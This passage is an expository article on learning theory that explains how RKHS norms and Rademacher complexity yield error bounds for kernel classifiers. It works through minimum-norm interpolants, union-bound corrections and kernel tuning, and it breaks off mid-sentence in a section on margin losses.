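# Kernel norms as guarantees on the error of learned classifiers

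## Kernels, function norms and what a guarantee promises

In machine learning, a kernel is a function that takes two inputs and returns a number that measures how similar they are. Every kernel generates a space of functions, and every function in that space has a norm, a number that stays small when the function changes little between similar inputs. If a classifier fits its training data and has a small norm, learning theorists can use the norm to prove a limit on how often it will give the wrong answer on new data.

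In binary classification, an unknown probability distribution P generates pairs (x, y), where x is an input, such as an image or a row of measurements, and y is a label, +1 or −1. The training sample consists of n pairs drawn independently from P. Learning produces a real-valued function f, and the sign of f(x) is the predicted label. The 0-1 error of f is the probability that f gives the wrong label on a new pair (X, Y) from P. Bartlett and Mendelson (2002), in *Rademacher and Gaussian Complexities*, write it as P(Yf(X) ≤ 0), which counts an output of exactly zero as a mistake.

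Nobody can compute the 0-1 error directly, because nobody has P. The share of training examples that f gets wrong is easy to compute, but it can mislead badly. Arora, Du and colleagues (2019), in *Fine-Grained Analysis of Optimization and Generalization for Overparameterized Two-Layer Neural Networks*, start from the observation that a large enough network reaches zero training error even on random labels. On new random labels the same network is wrong half the time. A guarantee therefore has to add something to the training error, and the usual form is this:

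With probability at least 1 − δ over the draw of the sample, every f in a class F satisfies

0-1 error ≤ (misfit on the training sample) + (penalty for the size of F).

The inequality has to hold for every f in F because people choose f after looking at the data. An inequality for one function fixed in advance would not cover the function that training picks. Bartlett and Mendelson measure the size of F by its Rademacher complexity, which is how well functions in F can match random signs on the training inputs. When F contains the functions with norm at most B, the penalty is roughly proportional to B/√n.

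The probability 1 − δ is over the random draw of the sample. If we repeated the whole procedure on many independent samples with δ = 0.05, we should expect the inequality to fail for at most one in twenty. For any one sample the inequality is either true or false, and δ is not the probability that the resulting classifier is bad. The inequality also concerns only new data from the same distribution P, so it does not apply if the classifier is used on data from a different distribution.

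The mathematics is much older than its use in learning. Stanisław Zaremba used a reproducing kernel in 1907 to study boundary value problems, and James Mercer studied kernels in integral equations two years later. Aronszajn's *Theory of reproducing kernels* (1950) set out the general theory. Around 2000, after support vector machines had made kernels popular, learning theorists used the norm to bound misclassification, and the 2002 paper by Bartlett and Mendelson contains one of the standard versions. In 2018, *To Understand Deep Learning We Need to Understand Kernel Learning*, by Belkin, Ma and Mandal, argued that norm bounds cannot explain why classifiers that fit noisy labels exactly still predict well. A year later, Arora and colleagues revived the approach for neural networks by showing that a kernel (a case of the neural tangent kernel, which approximates the training of very wide networks)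 yields an error bound for wide two-layer networks.

### Kernels and the functions they generate

Formally, a kernel is a symmetric function k(x, x′) for which the sum Σᵢ Σⱼ cᵢcⱼk(xᵢ, xⱼ) is never negative, whatever inputs xᵢ and real coefficients cᵢ one puts in. Its values on the training inputs form the n × n kernel matrix K, with entries Kᵢⱼ = k(xᵢ, xⱼ), and the condition means that K has no negative eigenvalues. Most of what follows needs the inverse K⁻¹, so it needs eigenvalues strictly above zero. Two common kernels meet that requirement whenever the training inputs are all distinct:

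- the Gaussian kernel, k(x, x′) = exp(−‖x − x′‖²/2σ²)
- the Laplace kernel, k(x, x′) = exp(−‖x − x′‖/σ)

Both equal 1 when x = x′ and fall towards 0 as the inputs move apart, at a rate set by the bandwidth σ. Papers define the bandwidth differently, which matters when checking someone else's numbers. Belkin and colleagues write the Gaussian kernel with 2σ² in the denominator, as here, while Kanagawa, Hennig and colleagues (2025), in *Gaussian Processes and Reproducing Kernel Hilbert Spaces*, write γ², so their γ is √2 times σ. Copying a bandwidth from one formula into the other without converting it changes K and everything that depends on it.

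Hold one argument fixed at an input z, and k(·, z) becomes a function of the other argument. For the two kernels above it is a bump centred on z. The reproducing kernel Hilbert space, or RKHS, contains all weighted sums of such bumps, f = Σ αᵢk(xᵢ, ·), along with the limits of sequences of such sums. Each kernel has exactly one RKHS. The inner product of two bumps in this space is the kernel value at their centres, ⟨k(·, x), k(·, x′)⟩ = k(x, x′), and so the RKHS norm of a weighted sum follows by multiplying out:

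‖f‖² = Σᵢ Σⱼ αᵢαⱼk(xᵢ, xⱼ) = αᵀKα.

Taking the inner product of f with the bump at x gives Σ αᵢk(xᵢ, x), which is just f(x). This is the reproducing property, f(x) = ⟨f, k(·, x)⟩, and it extends to the limits as well. It turns a question about the value of f at a point into a question about an inner product, where the Cauchy–Schwarz inequality applies. Since the bump at x has squared norm k(x, x),

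|f(x)| = |⟨f, k(·, x)⟩| ≤ ‖f‖ √k(x, x).

The Gaussian and Laplace kernels satisfy k(x, x) = 1, so no output of f can exceed the norm of f in absolute value. A function that outputs +1 or −1 on even one training input must therefore have norm at least 1.

The same argument limits how much f can change. Fiedler (2023), in *Lipschitz and Hölder continuity in Reproducing Kernel Hilbert Spaces*, sets it out: the difference f(x) − f(x′) is the inner product of f with k(·, x) − k(·, x′), and so

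|f(x) − f(x′)| ≤ ‖f‖ d(x, x′), where d(x, x′)² = k(x, x) − 2k(x, x′) + k(x′, x′).

Suppose two inputs have similarity 0.9 under a kernel with k(x, x) = 1. The distance between them in the kernel's feature space is then d = √0.2, or about 0.45. A function of norm 1 can differ by at most d between them, and a function that outputs +1 at one and −1 at the other needs a norm of at least 2/d, or about 4.5.

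The distance d is defined by the kernel and can behave quite differently from ordinary distance between inputs. For inputs a short distance r apart, d is about r/σ under the Gaussian kernel but about √(2r/σ) under the Laplace kernel, which is far larger. So a function with a modest norm in the Laplace RKHS can still change steeply over short distances. Fiedler notes more generally that a Lipschitz kernel (one whose change is at most a constant times the ordinary distance between inputs) need not generate Lipschitz functions.

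A function's norm depends on the kernel, so a claim that a function "has a small norm" must name the kernel. Kanagawa and colleagues explain that, in one dimension, the Laplace RKHS consists of functions whose first derivative exists in a weak sense and is square-integrable, while every function in the Gaussian RKHS is infinitely differentiable. The function exp(−|x − z|/σ) has norm exactly 1 in the Laplace RKHS because it is the Laplace kernel centred at z. It has a corner at z, so it does not belong to the Gaussian RKHS.

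### The smallest function that fits every label

Many functions in an RKHS can fit the same n labels. The minimum-norm interpolant is the one with the smallest norm, and it is a weighted sum of the bumps k(·, xᵢ) at the training inputs. To see why, suppose f is any function in the RKHS with f(xᵢ) = yᵢ for every training example. Then f = g + r, where g is a weighted sum of the bumps and r is orthogonal to all of them. By the reproducing property, r(xᵢ) = ⟨r, k(·, xᵢ)⟩ = 0, so g already fits every label. Orthogonality also gives ‖f‖² = ‖g‖² + ‖r‖², so dropping r reduces the norm unless r is already zero.

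The interpolant therefore has the form Σ αᵢk(xᵢ, ·). Requiring it to match the labels gives the linear system Kα = y, whose solution is α = K⁻¹y. Its squared norm is

s = αᵀKα = yᵀK⁻¹KK⁻¹y = yᵀK⁻¹y.

This number s, the kernel complexity, depends only on the kernel, the training inputs and the labels, so one can compute it without training a model. It is also relevant to ordinary training because, as Belkin and colleagues note, gradient descent on a strictly convex loss, started from zero, converges to exactly this interpolant. The construction fails when the same input appears twice with different labels, since no function can fit both.

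An example with two training inputs shows what s measures. Let k(x, x) = 1 and let ρ be the similarity between the inputs, so that K = [[1, ρ], [ρ, 1]] and K⁻¹ = [[1, −ρ], [−ρ, 1]]/(1 − ρ²). Equal labels give s = (2 − 2ρ)/(1 − ρ²) = 2/(1 + ρ). Opposite labels give s = (2 + 2ρ)/(1 − ρ²) = 2/(1 − ρ).

| Similarity ρ | s with equal labels | s with opposite labels |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 2 | 2 |
| 0.5 | 1.33 | 4 |
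| 0.9 | 1.05 | 20 |
| 0.99 | 1.005 | 200 |

When the inputs have nothing in common (ρ = 0), the squared norm is the same for equal and opposite labels. At ρ = 0.9, fitting two equal labels takes a squared norm of about 1.05, compared with 1 for a single label, because one broad bump fits both. The coefficients are about 0.53 each. Opposite labels need coefficients of +10 and −10, which give two large bumps that nearly cancel everywhere but still produce +1 at one input and −1 at the other. The squared norm is then 20, which is exactly the minimum that the inequality on |f(x) − f(x′)| allows (2²/0.2 = 20), so the inequality is tight for two points with opposite labels.

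When inputs are close together, these figures depend heavily on the choice of kernel. For two inputs a hundredth of a bandwidth apart with opposite labels, s is about 201 under the Laplace kernel and about 40,000 under the Gaussian kernel.

Adding a training example cannot lower s. The interpolant of the larger sample also fits the smaller one, so its norm is at least that of the smaller sample's interpolant. A few awkward pairs therefore set a lower bound on s that still holds when more data is added.

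### The learned function and the target function

"The function has a small norm" can refer to the learned function or to the target function f*, the unknown rule that relates inputs to labels, and people often confuse the two. Anyone can check whether the learned function has a small norm by computing αᵀKα from its coefficients, but a small norm for f* is an assumption, because the n labels are the only information available about f*.

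The bound in Bartlett and Mendelson uses the norm of the learned function. Wu (2021), in *Kernel methods, representer theorem and RKHSs*, proves a bound for kernel regression with a norm penalty and noise-free labels. The right-hand side of that bound contains ‖f*‖, the norm of the target function, and no property of the learned function. Substituting a computed αᵀKα, the squared norm of the learned function, into Wu's theorem therefore doesn't prove a bound on the error, because the theorem requires an upper limit on ‖f*‖.

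*A Priori Estimates of the Population Risk for Two-layer Neural Networks* (2018) borrows long-standing terms for this distinction from the numerical analysis of the finite element method. An a priori estimate depends on the true solution, and an a posteriori estimate depends on the computed one. According to *Towards a Mathematical Understanding of Neural Network-Based Machine Learning* (2020), the value of the norm in an a priori estimate is unknown, while an a posteriori estimate controls only the gap between training error and true error. An a posteriori estimate can always be obtained by choosing a strong enough norm, even if the functions in question cannot approximate the target.

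The complaint about a posteriori estimates has less force for someone certifying a single classifier. An interpolant has zero training error, so a bound on the gap is a bound on the whole error, as Arora and colleagues point out for their networks. They also object to the alternative used in earlier work, which assumes that some small unknown network fits the distribution well, because they consider this hard to verify from data even after training. *Variational Principles and Machine Learning* (2026) similarly argues that an upper bound computable from quantities available during training can indicate reliability where no complete convergence theory exists. The complaint does hold for prediction. A small s at n = 1,000 is not enough to predict s at n = 10,000, and a claim about larger samples requires an assumption about the target.

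The two norms do have a one-way connection. Suppose that f* lies in the RKHS and that the labels come from it without noise, yᵢ = f*(xᵢ). Then f* is one of the functions that fit the labels, and the smallest such function cannot be larger than f*. Hence

s ≤ ‖f*‖² at every n.

The interpolant f̂ is the projection of f* onto the span of the training bumps, so s falls short of ‖f*‖² by exactly ‖f* − f̂‖². As the sample grows, s never decreases and never exceeds ‖f*‖², so √(s/n) is at most ‖f*‖/√n, which shrinks as n grows. Wu's proof relies on the analogous fact that the learned function's norm cannot exceed ‖f*‖.

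A small s does not show that ‖f*‖ is small, because s only bounds ‖f*‖² from below. For example, s is 1.05 for the two inputs with similarity 0.9 and equal labels. A target that equals +1 at both inputs and −1 halfway between them produces the same labels and the same s, but its squared norm under the Gaussian kernel is at least 76, since the midpoint has similarity 0.974 to each input. A large s can, however, refute an assumed limit on ‖f*‖. If we assume that ‖f*‖ ≤ 10 and the data give s = 400, then no noise-free target within that limit could have produced the labels.

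Requiring f* to lie in the RKHS is also a strong condition when the labels are ±1. With a continuous kernel, every function in the RKHS is continuous, so f* can equal +1 or −1 at every input that can occur only if there is a gap between the two classes in input space. If inputs fill a connected region that contains both classes, no such f* exists and the inequality does not apply.

### When a bound is vacuous

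A valid bound on the 0-1 error can still be too high to be useful. The error is never more than 1, so a bound of 1 or more adds no information. When two classes are equally common, a coin flip is wrong half the time, so in practice a bound needs to be below 1/2. A bound of exactly 1/2 shows only that the classifier is no worse than chance. When the classes are unequal, the threshold is lower. If 5% of labels are +1, a classifier that always answers −1 has an error of 5%, and a bound of 20% does not show that the learned classifier improves on it. Belkin and colleagues observe that for noisy data a useful bound must fall between 1 and the Bayes risk, which is the error of the best possible rule.

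The theorem in Bartlett and Mendelson shows how little norm it takes to get there. For a kernel with k(x, x) = 1 and a function of norm at most B that fits every ±1 label exactly, their inequality becomes

0-1 error ≤ 4B/√n + 9√(ln(4/δ)/2n),

where B is a limit chosen before anyone sees the sample. With n = 10,000 and δ = 0.05 the last term is about 0.13. A limit of B = 5 then gives a bound of 0.33, which means something. B = 10 gives 0.53, and B = 22 gives more than 1.

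B = 10 corresponds to s = 100. Five pairs of training examples are enough to reach that if the two inputs in each pair have similarity 0.9 and opposite labels, and the similarity between different pairs is close to zero. Each pair adds 20 to s, and the other 9,990 examples cannot reduce the total. With better constants, the bound would allow more such pairs, but it would still depend on B/√n.

A bad choice of kernel can make the bound vacuous even when the data contain no awkward pairs. If the bandwidth is so narrow that each training input is similar only to itself, K is nearly the identity matrix and s is nearly n, whatever the labels are. The interpolant then has norm close to √n, and the first term of the bound is close to 4 at every sample size.

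## Proving a bound for all functions of limited norm

The inequality behind those figures has a short proof. The proof first bounds how well functions of small norm can match random signs, then shows that the gap between training loss and true loss is at most about twice that amount. Newer versions of the inequality halve the constant on B/√n and cut the constant on the last term from 9 to 3.

### Matching random signs

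Let σ₁, …, σₙ be independent random signs, each +1 or −1 with probability 1/2. The empirical Rademacher complexity of a class F on the training inputs is

R̂(F) = E_σ sup_{f in F} (1/n) Σ σᵢf(xᵢ).

For each draw of the signs, we find the function in F whose outputs line up best with them, and then average how well they line up over all draws. The complexity is 0 for a class containing one function, because the signs average out, and 1 for a class of ±1-valued functions that can produce every pattern of signs. It does not depend on the training labels.

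*Mathematics of Data Science* (2026) motivates the signs with a random split of the sample into a training half and a test half. The difference between the error rates of f on the two halves is (2/n) Σ σᵢeᵢ, where eᵢ is 1 if f gets example i wrong and 0 otherwise, and σᵢ is ±1 depending on which half contains the example. If some function in F can match random signs, a low error on one half is weak evidence of a low error on the other.

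For the ball of functions with ‖f‖ ≤ B, the calculation takes a few lines. The reproducing property turns the sum into an inner product, Σ σᵢf(xᵢ) = ⟨f, Σ σᵢk(xᵢ, ·)⟩. By Cauchy–Schwarz this is at most B times the norm of Σ σᵢk(xᵢ, ·), with equality when f points in the same direction. That norm is √(σᵀKσ), and so

R̂(ball) = (B/n) E√(σᵀKσ) ≤ (B/n) √(E σᵀKσ) = (B/n) √(Σ k(xᵢ, xᵢ)).

The inequality follows from Jensen's inequality, because the average of a square root is at most the square root of the average. The last equality holds because σᵢσⱼ averages to zero when i ≠ j, which leaves only the diagonal of K. Wu (2025) uses the same steps in *Theoretical Analysis of KRR*. When k(x, x) = 1, the result is B/√n.

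Jensen's inequality is the only step that loosens the bound, and it does so by at most a factor of √2. Patel (2026) notes in *What Environment Invariance Identifies* that the complexity is also at least (B/n)√(Σ k(xᵢ, xᵢ)/2).

### From training loss to true loss

Let ℓ be a loss with values between 0 and 1, applied to the margin yf(x), and write ℓ∘F for the class of functions (x, y) ↦ ℓ(yf(x)) with f in F. With probability at least 1 − δ, every f in F satisfies

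population loss ≤ training loss + 2R̂(ℓ∘F) + 3√(ln(2/δ)/2n).

The proof in *Mathematics of Data Science* bounds G, the largest gap between population loss and training loss over all f in F. An upper bound on G also bounds this gap for every f in F.

Replacing one training example changes any training loss by at most 1/n, so it changes G by at most 1/n too. By McDiarmid's inequality, a function of independent variables with this property is rarely far above its mean. In this case, G ≤ E[G] + √(ln(1/δ)/2n) with probability at least 1 − δ.

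To bound E[G], we introduce a second, hypothetical sample of n examples from P, called the "ghost sample". The population loss of f is its expected loss on the ghost sample, so E[G] is at most the expected largest difference between ghost loss and training loss. Swapping training example i with ghost example i reverses the sign of the i-th difference, but the expectation stays the same because the two are independent draws from the same distribution. We can therefore multiply each difference by a random sign without changing the expectation. Separating the ghost terms from the training terms then bounds E[G] by twice the Rademacher complexity, averaged over samples.

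The last step is to replace that average with the complexity on the sample we have. Changing one example changes R̂ by at most 1/n, so McDiarmid's inequality applies again. We allow each of the two uses a failure probability of δ/2. The first adds √(ln(2/δ)/2n) to the bound, and the second adds twice as much because the complexity is multiplied by 2, so the total is 3√(ln(2/δ)/2n). *Entangled Kernels* (2021) restates the textbook version for losses between 0 and M, in which this term becomes 3M√(ln(2/δ)/2n).

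The bound is slightly tighter for kernels with k(x, x) = 1. The complexity of the function class is then at most B/√n on every sample, so the second use of McDiarmid's inequality is unnecessary and the last term shrinks to √(ln(1/δ)/2n). At n = 10,000 and δ = 0.05, the term is 0.012 instead of 0.041. The figures below use the general form.

### Contraction

The theorem uses the complexity of the losses. The contraction lemma, usually credited to Talagrand, bounds this using the complexity of the functions, which we have already calculated for the ball. If ℓ is L-Lipschitz, meaning that its value changes by at most L times the change in its argument, then R̂(ℓ∘F) ≤ L·R̂(F).

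We can see why from the case of one training example. Averaging over its sign gives half the largest value of ℓ(yf(x)) − ℓ(yg(x)) over pairs f, g in F, which is at most L/2 times the largest |f(x) − g(x)|. We can drop the absolute value because f and g can be swapped, so this bound equals L times the complexity of F. With more examples, we remove ℓ from one example at a time, keeping the other signs fixed.

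For a kernel with k(x, x) = 1, every f with ‖f‖ ≤ B therefore satisfies

population loss ≤ training loss + 2LB/√n + 3√(ln(2/δ)/2n).

A loss that falls linearly from 1 at margin 0 to 0 at margin 1 has L = 1 and is never below the 0-1 error, so the right-hand side also bounds the 0-1 error. An interpolant of ±1 labels has zero training loss, so with n = 10,000 and δ = 0.05, the bound on its error is 0.14 for B = 5 and 0.24 for B = 10. Bartlett and Mendelson's constants gave 0.33 and 0.53. Their first constant is twice as large because their definition of complexity has an absolute value around the sum, and contraction for that version adds an extra factor of 2.

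The 0-1 loss jumps at margin zero, so it is not Lipschitz and the lemma does not apply to it. Squared loss is Lipschitz only on a bounded range. Wu uses the fact that t² has slope at most 2M on [−M, M], which makes the complexity grow with the square of the norm. For ±1 labels and B = 10, an output can differ from its label by as much as 11, and at n = 10,000 the theorem limits the squared loss of an interpolant to about 9.3, while the function that always outputs zero has a squared loss of 1. So even for a classifier trained with squared loss, it is much better to evaluate the bound with a loss that stays between 0 and 1.

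### A norm read off after training

The theorem requires the radius B of the ball to be fixed before anyone sees the data. In practice people train first and compute ‖f‖ afterwards, and setting B = ‖f‖ in the formula is then not valid. For each B, the inequality fails on a set of samples with probability at most δ. These sets can differ from one B to the next, so the probability that a sample falls in at least one of them may be much larger than δ. *Introduction to Machine Learning* (2024) warns against the same mistake of optimising a bound over a margin parameter, because events that are each likely may not be likely to all hold at once.

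We can fix this by proving the inequality for all the radii B = 1, 2, …, m at once, allowing each a failure probability of δ/m. By the union bound, the probability that at least one of the m inequalities fails is then at most δ. After training, we round ‖f‖ up to the next integer and use that as B. The only change to the formula is that ln(2/δ) becomes ln(2m/δ).

When n = 10,000, the term 2B/√n reaches 1 at B = 50, so the whole-number radii from 1 to 50 cover every case where the bound could be informative. Covering all 50 raises the last term of the bound from 0.041 to 0.058. For a classifier with norm 9.3, we round up to B = 10 and get a bound of 0.26.

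The list of radii can also be the unlimited list 1, 2, 4, 8, …, with a failure probability of δ/((j + 1)(j + 2)) allowed for the radius 2ʲ, since these probabilities add up to δ. For a norm that rounds up to 2ʲ, the term ln(2/δ) then increases by ln((j + 1)(j + 2)), which grows only like the logarithm of the logarithm of the norm. But rounding up to a power of two can nearly double B, which raises the bound far more than the added logarithm does. The same classifier would get B = 16 and a bound of 0.38, so the integer list is the better choice here.

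*The Nyström method for convex loss functions* (2020) makes this repair for an RKHS norm with a penalty λ‖f‖² in training. The additional term is log(1 + log₂(3 + ℓ₀κ²/λ)), where ℓ₀ is the loss at output zero and κ² is the largest value of k(x, x). With λ = 0.0001 and ℓ₀ = κ² = 1, it is about 2.7, compared with 3.0 for log(1/δ). Neural networks need a larger additional term because they have many norms to cover. *Explaining generalization in deep learning* (2021) needs a grid over as many as 4D² norms, where D is the depth of the network, so the logarithm grows by a factor of D².

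Penalised training can avoid the grid. Ying and Campbell (2009), in *Generalization Bounds for Learning the Kernel*, compare the trained function with the zero function, which has loss 1 and penalty 0. The trained function cannot have a larger objective, so λ‖f‖² ≤ 1 and ‖f‖ ≤ 1/√λ. This gives a valid B in advance if λ was not tuned on the same data, but this B is often much larger than the norm of the trained function.

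### A kernel tuned on the same data

Each kernel has its own ball of functions with limited norm. If the data influenced the choice of kernel, the bound has to hold on the union of the balls for all the kernels that could have been chosen.

Tuning of this kind is routine. *The Confidence Score* (2026), for example, computes a score for Gaussian kernels over a range of bandwidths, on eight datasets and on subsets of the MNIST handwritten digits, and picks the bandwidth with the highest score. If the candidates form a finite list fixed before anyone sees the data, the union bound is enough. With 20 bandwidths and 50 radii there are 1,000 pairs, each pair gets δ/1,000, and the last term becomes 0.069. Van der Laan (2026) notes in *A Researcher's Guide to Empirical Risk Minimization* that controlling K events at once typically adds a log K term. The bound holds whether the pair is chosen by cross-validation,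 by a score, or because it gives the smallest bound.

A search over a continuous range needs a different argument. For a union of balls of radius B, the complexity is (B/n) E sup √(σᵀKσ), with the supremum taken over kernels. Because the best kernel depends on the signs, the off-diagonal terms no longer cancel. Ying and Campbell measure what is left over by the "Rademacher chaos complexity",

U = E_σ sup_k |(1/n) Σ_{i<j} σᵢσⱼk(xᵢ, xⱼ)|.

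For kernels with k(x, x) = 1, the complexity of the union is at most B√((1 + 2U)/n), so learning the kernel instead of fixing it in advance multiplies the bound by √(1 + 2U).

They then prove that U ≤ C(1 + κ)²d ln(2en²), where C is a universal constant and d is the pseudo-dimension of the family of kernels. The pseudo-dimension is the largest number of input pairs, each with its own threshold, for which the family contains a kernel for every combination of values above and below the thresholds. For Gaussian kernels of all widths, d is 1, because widening the kernel raises the similarity of every pair and so can't raise one while lowering another. Tuning a Gaussian width therefore multiplies the bound by a factor of order √(ln n), and the bound still shrinks at nearly 1/√n. An earlier bound by Ying and Zhou shrank only at about n^(−1/4).

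The rate is good, but the bound is a poor certificate because the proof does not give C. Even if C were 1, the factor would be about 13 at n = 10,000, and the bound would be vacuous for a norm of 10. Srebro and Ben-David's earlier bound has explicit constants, but in the form that Ying and Campbell restate, it comes to about 6.9 for the same norm and sample size. Estimating U directly is more promising, since U depends only on the inputs and on random signs that anyone can simulate.

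Some algorithms also learn a weighted mixture of p base kernels. *New Generalization Bounds for Learning Kernels* (Cortes, Mohri and Rostamizadeh, 2009) reports that one of the first bounds for this problem, by Lanckriet and colleagues, was always larger than 1. It proves that mixtures with non-negative weights summing to 1 multiply the complexity by at most √(2e⌈ln p⌉). If the squares of the weights sum to 1 instead, the factor is 2p^(1/4). *Localized Multiple Kernel Learning* (2015) reports that the logarithmic dependence on p is tight. *Optimality Implies Kernel Sum Classifiers are Statistically Efficient* (2019) shows that letting an algorithm sum any subset of the base kernels introduces a similar factor, √(ln p), compared with using one fixed subset.

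The logarithm grows slowly, but it multiplies the main term, while the union bound only adds to the smaller term. The table compares their effects for an interpolant with a norm between 9 and 10, at n = 10,000 and δ = 0.05.

| How the kernel and radius were chosen | Bound |
|---|---|
| Both fixed in advance | 0.24 |
| Radius from a list of 50 | 0.26 |
| Radius from a list of 50, kernel from a list of 20 | 0.27 |
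| Kernel chosen on half the data, bound computed on the other half | 0.36 |
| Any mixture of 20 base kernels (Cortes and colleagues) | 0.87 |

Someone who wants a usable bound should therefore list the candidate kernels first and search only among them. If no list is possible, for instance because the kernel uses features learned by a network, one can split the data in half and choose the kernel using the first half. The theorem then holds on the second half for every function in the ball, so the final classifier can still train on all the data.

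*Tight Bounds for Data-driven Multiple Hyper-parameter Tuning with Structured Loss Function* (2026) also gives bounds for tuned hyperparameters, but its hyperparameters have to work on new problem instances drawn from a distribution of problems. Those bounds do not help here, because the question is how one classifier does on new examples of one problem.

### What the trace leaves out

The sum Σ k(xᵢ, xᵢ) is the trace of K, and the bound on the ball uses no other information about K. Functions in the RKHS can produce any pattern of labels on the sample if K is the identity, but only constants if every entry of K is 1. Both matrices have trace n, and the complexity of the ball is B/√n for the identity and about 0.80B/√n for the all-ones matrix. So for a fixed B, the bound hardly distinguishes a very flexible kernel from a nearly useless one, and the choice of kernel affects it almost entirely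 through the norm needed to fit the labels.

Let λ̂₁ ≥ λ̂₂ ≥ … be the eigenvalues of K/n. Each eigenvalue corresponds to a pattern of outputs on the training inputs, and a function of norm 1 that follows pattern i has a mean squared output of λ̂ᵢ. If the eigenvalues fall quickly, functions of moderate norm can produce only a few of these patterns at a noticeable size.

Bartlett, Bousquet and Mendelson (2004), in *Local Rademacher Complexities*, explain why the global complexity cannot exploit this. It counts every function in the ball, including many with large errors that training would never select, and it cannot give a rate better than 1/√n. Their alternative is to measure only the functions near the best one. For functions in the unit ball with mean squared output at most r on the sample, the complexity is at most

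√((2/n) Σ min(r, λ̂ᵢ)).

When r is large, this equals the trace bound up to a factor of √2. A small r caps each pattern's contribution at r, so the strongest patterns no longer dominate the sum.

Wu describes how to use this by repetition. A first, crude bound shows that the learned function lies within some distance of the target. Applying the bound again to the functions within that distance gives a smaller distance, and so on until the estimate stops improving. The stopping point is a fixed point r*, and Bartlett and colleagues show that, up to a constant, it is at most the smallest value over h of

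h/n + √((1/n) Σ_{i>h} λ̂ᵢ).

The top h patterns add h/n to the bound, as in a regression with h parameters, and only the remaining patterns contribute at the slower rate. Setting h = 0 recovers the 1/√n bound. When the eigenvalues decay exponentially, the bound is about (log n)/n.

Suppose the eigenvalues decay like 1/i², roughly as they do for the Laplace kernel on an interval. The eigenvalues beyond the h-th then sum to about 1/h, so the two terms balance at h = n^(1/3) and the rate is n^(−2/3). At n = 10,000 that is about 0.002, compared with 0.01 for 1/√n. For eigenvalues that decay like i^(−β), Wu derives the rate n^(−β/(β+1)) for the squared error of kernel ridge regression, which penalizes the squared norm.

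These faster rates have limitations that the basic theorem does not. They bound only the excess loss, which is how much worse the learned function is than the best function in the ball, and nobody knows the loss of that best function. They also require the variance of the excess loss to shrink along with its mean. Squared loss on a bounded convex class satisfies this, but a loss that levels off at 1 need not. The constants are also large, and one of the main results of Bartlett and colleagues multiplies r* by 705. Ignoring any other constants, 705n^(−2/3) drops below n^(−1/2) only at about 10¹⁷ examples. They say that a more careful proof would replace 705 by 7, which would lower this to about 118,000.

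*Approximation beats concentration?* (2018) uses the smoothness of radial kernels such as the Gaussian to prove much tighter limits on the capacity of their norm balls. However, the trace bound is still the practical choice for getting a defensible bound at n = 10,000. Eigenvalue decay is more useful for comparing kernels, and Bartlett and colleagues suggest it as a heuristic for this.

### What each assumption does

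Independence of the examples is the most important assumption, because both McDiarmid's inequality and the sign swap depend on it. Suppose someone expands 1,000 independent examples to 10,000 by adding nine copies of each. The smallest-norm function that fits the labels stays the same, yet at B = 10 the main term 2B/√n appears to fall from 0.63 to 0.20. Video frames, repeated scans of one patient and augmented images cause the same problem, but it is harder to notice. A safe correction is to keep one example from each independent group, picked without looking at the results, and to compute n and the training loss from those. The classifier can still train on all the examples, since the theorem covers every function with norm at most B.

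The proof requires the distribution to stay the same because it uses a ghost sample to represent future data and swaps points between it and the training sample, which is valid only if both samples have the same distribution. If a fraction ε of future cases come from another source, the error on those cases could be as high as 1, so the guarantee weakens to (1 − ε) × bound + ε. At ε = 0.1, for example, a bound of 0.26 becomes 0.33, but ε cannot be determined from the training sample.

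Filtering the sample also breaks this assumption. Deleting a few close pairs with opposite labels can greatly reduce s, but the remaining examples are no longer a random sample from P. The valid alternative is to keep those pairs, choose a smoother function that gets some of them wrong, and count the mistakes in the training loss.

The other assumptions are easier to check:

- The loss must have a known range. If the range is M instead of 1, the last term grows by a factor of M, and with no upper limit McDiarmid's inequality gives nothing.
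- The loss must be Lipschitz. Otherwise a limit on the norm of f says nothing about the complexity of the losses.
- The diagonal values k(x, x) must be bounded if we want to use B/√n. For a kernel such as xᵀx′ on unbounded inputs, we can use the measured trace instead and keep the factor of 3 in the last term.
- The lists of radii and kernels must predate the data. A list that someone extends after seeing disappointing results is no longer the list that the union bound covered.

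The proof assumes nothing about the target function, which need not belong to the RKHS, or about the training method that produced f. The bound also holds when labels are noisy, but it can then be useless. *On Uniform Convergence and Low-Norm Interpolation Learning* (2020) describes a noisy regression problem in which the minimum-norm interpolant approaches the best possible error while the norm-ball bound becomes uninformative.

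## Turning a bound on loss into a bound on 0-1 error

The 0-1 error depends only on the sign of f(x), so multiplying f by 0.001 makes the norm a thousand times smaller without changing the error. As Belkin and colleagues point out, scaling down an interpolant gives a classifier with no training mistakes and a norm as small as we like. If we put the 0-1 loss directly into the uniform bound, limiting the norm has no effect, because the functions with ‖f‖ ≤ B produce the same classifiers for every B > 0. With a Gaussian kernel and distinct inputs, those classifiers can match any pattern of labels on the sample, so the complexity term 2R̂ equals 1 at every sample size.

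A norm is informative about errors only relative to the size of the outputs, so we need a loss that depends on output size and is never below the 0-1 loss.

### Clipping the absolute loss

One such loss is min(|f(x) − y|, 1). When the label y is +1 or −1, an output f(x) that is zero or has the wrong sign is at least 1 away from y, so every mistake has a loss of exactly 1. Correct outputs have a loss between 0 and 1, so the average loss is at least the 0-1 error. The loss changes by at most as much as f(x) does, so its Lipschitz constant is 1.

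The minimum-norm interpolant has zero training loss and norm √s. Before the correction for a norm read off after training, the uniform bound for a kernel with k(x, x) = 1 becomes

0-1 error ≤ 2√(s/n) + 3√(ln(2/δ)/2n).

With s = 100 and δ = 0.05, the two terms are 0.20 and 0.04 at n = 10,000, which gives the bound of 0.24 found earlier for B = 10. At n = 1,000 they are 0.63 and 0.13, which gives 0.76. Correcting with a list of whole-number radii raises the bounds to about 0.26 and 0.80. Without the correction, the bound is 24.1/√n, so a bound of 0.1 requires about 58,000 examples and a bound of 0.01 requires about 5.8 million. Both figures assume that s stays at 100 as the sample grows.

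The leading term alone exceeds 1/2 when s is greater than n/16, which is 625 at n = 10,000 and about 62 at n = 1,000. Including the last term lowers these thresholds to about 527 and 34.

In Arora and colleagues' bound for wide two-layer networks, the term √(2s/n) is this same leading term for a kernel with k(x, x) = 1/2.

For a classifier that doesn't interpolate, clipped absolute loss can make the bound slightly looser than necessary, because it penalizes some correct outputs. For example, an output of 2.5 for a label of +1 has the correct sign, but its loss is 1. The loss from the previous section avoids this problem because it is 0 whenever the margin is at least 1.

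### Trading margin for mistakes

We can also let the loss reach zero at a margin γ other than 1. Ying and Campbell call this the margin cost function: it is 1 for margins up to 0, then falls linearly to 0 at margin γ. Its slope is 1/γ, and it is zero for every example with margin γ or more. For a kernel with k(x, x) = 1 and a function with norm at most B, this gives

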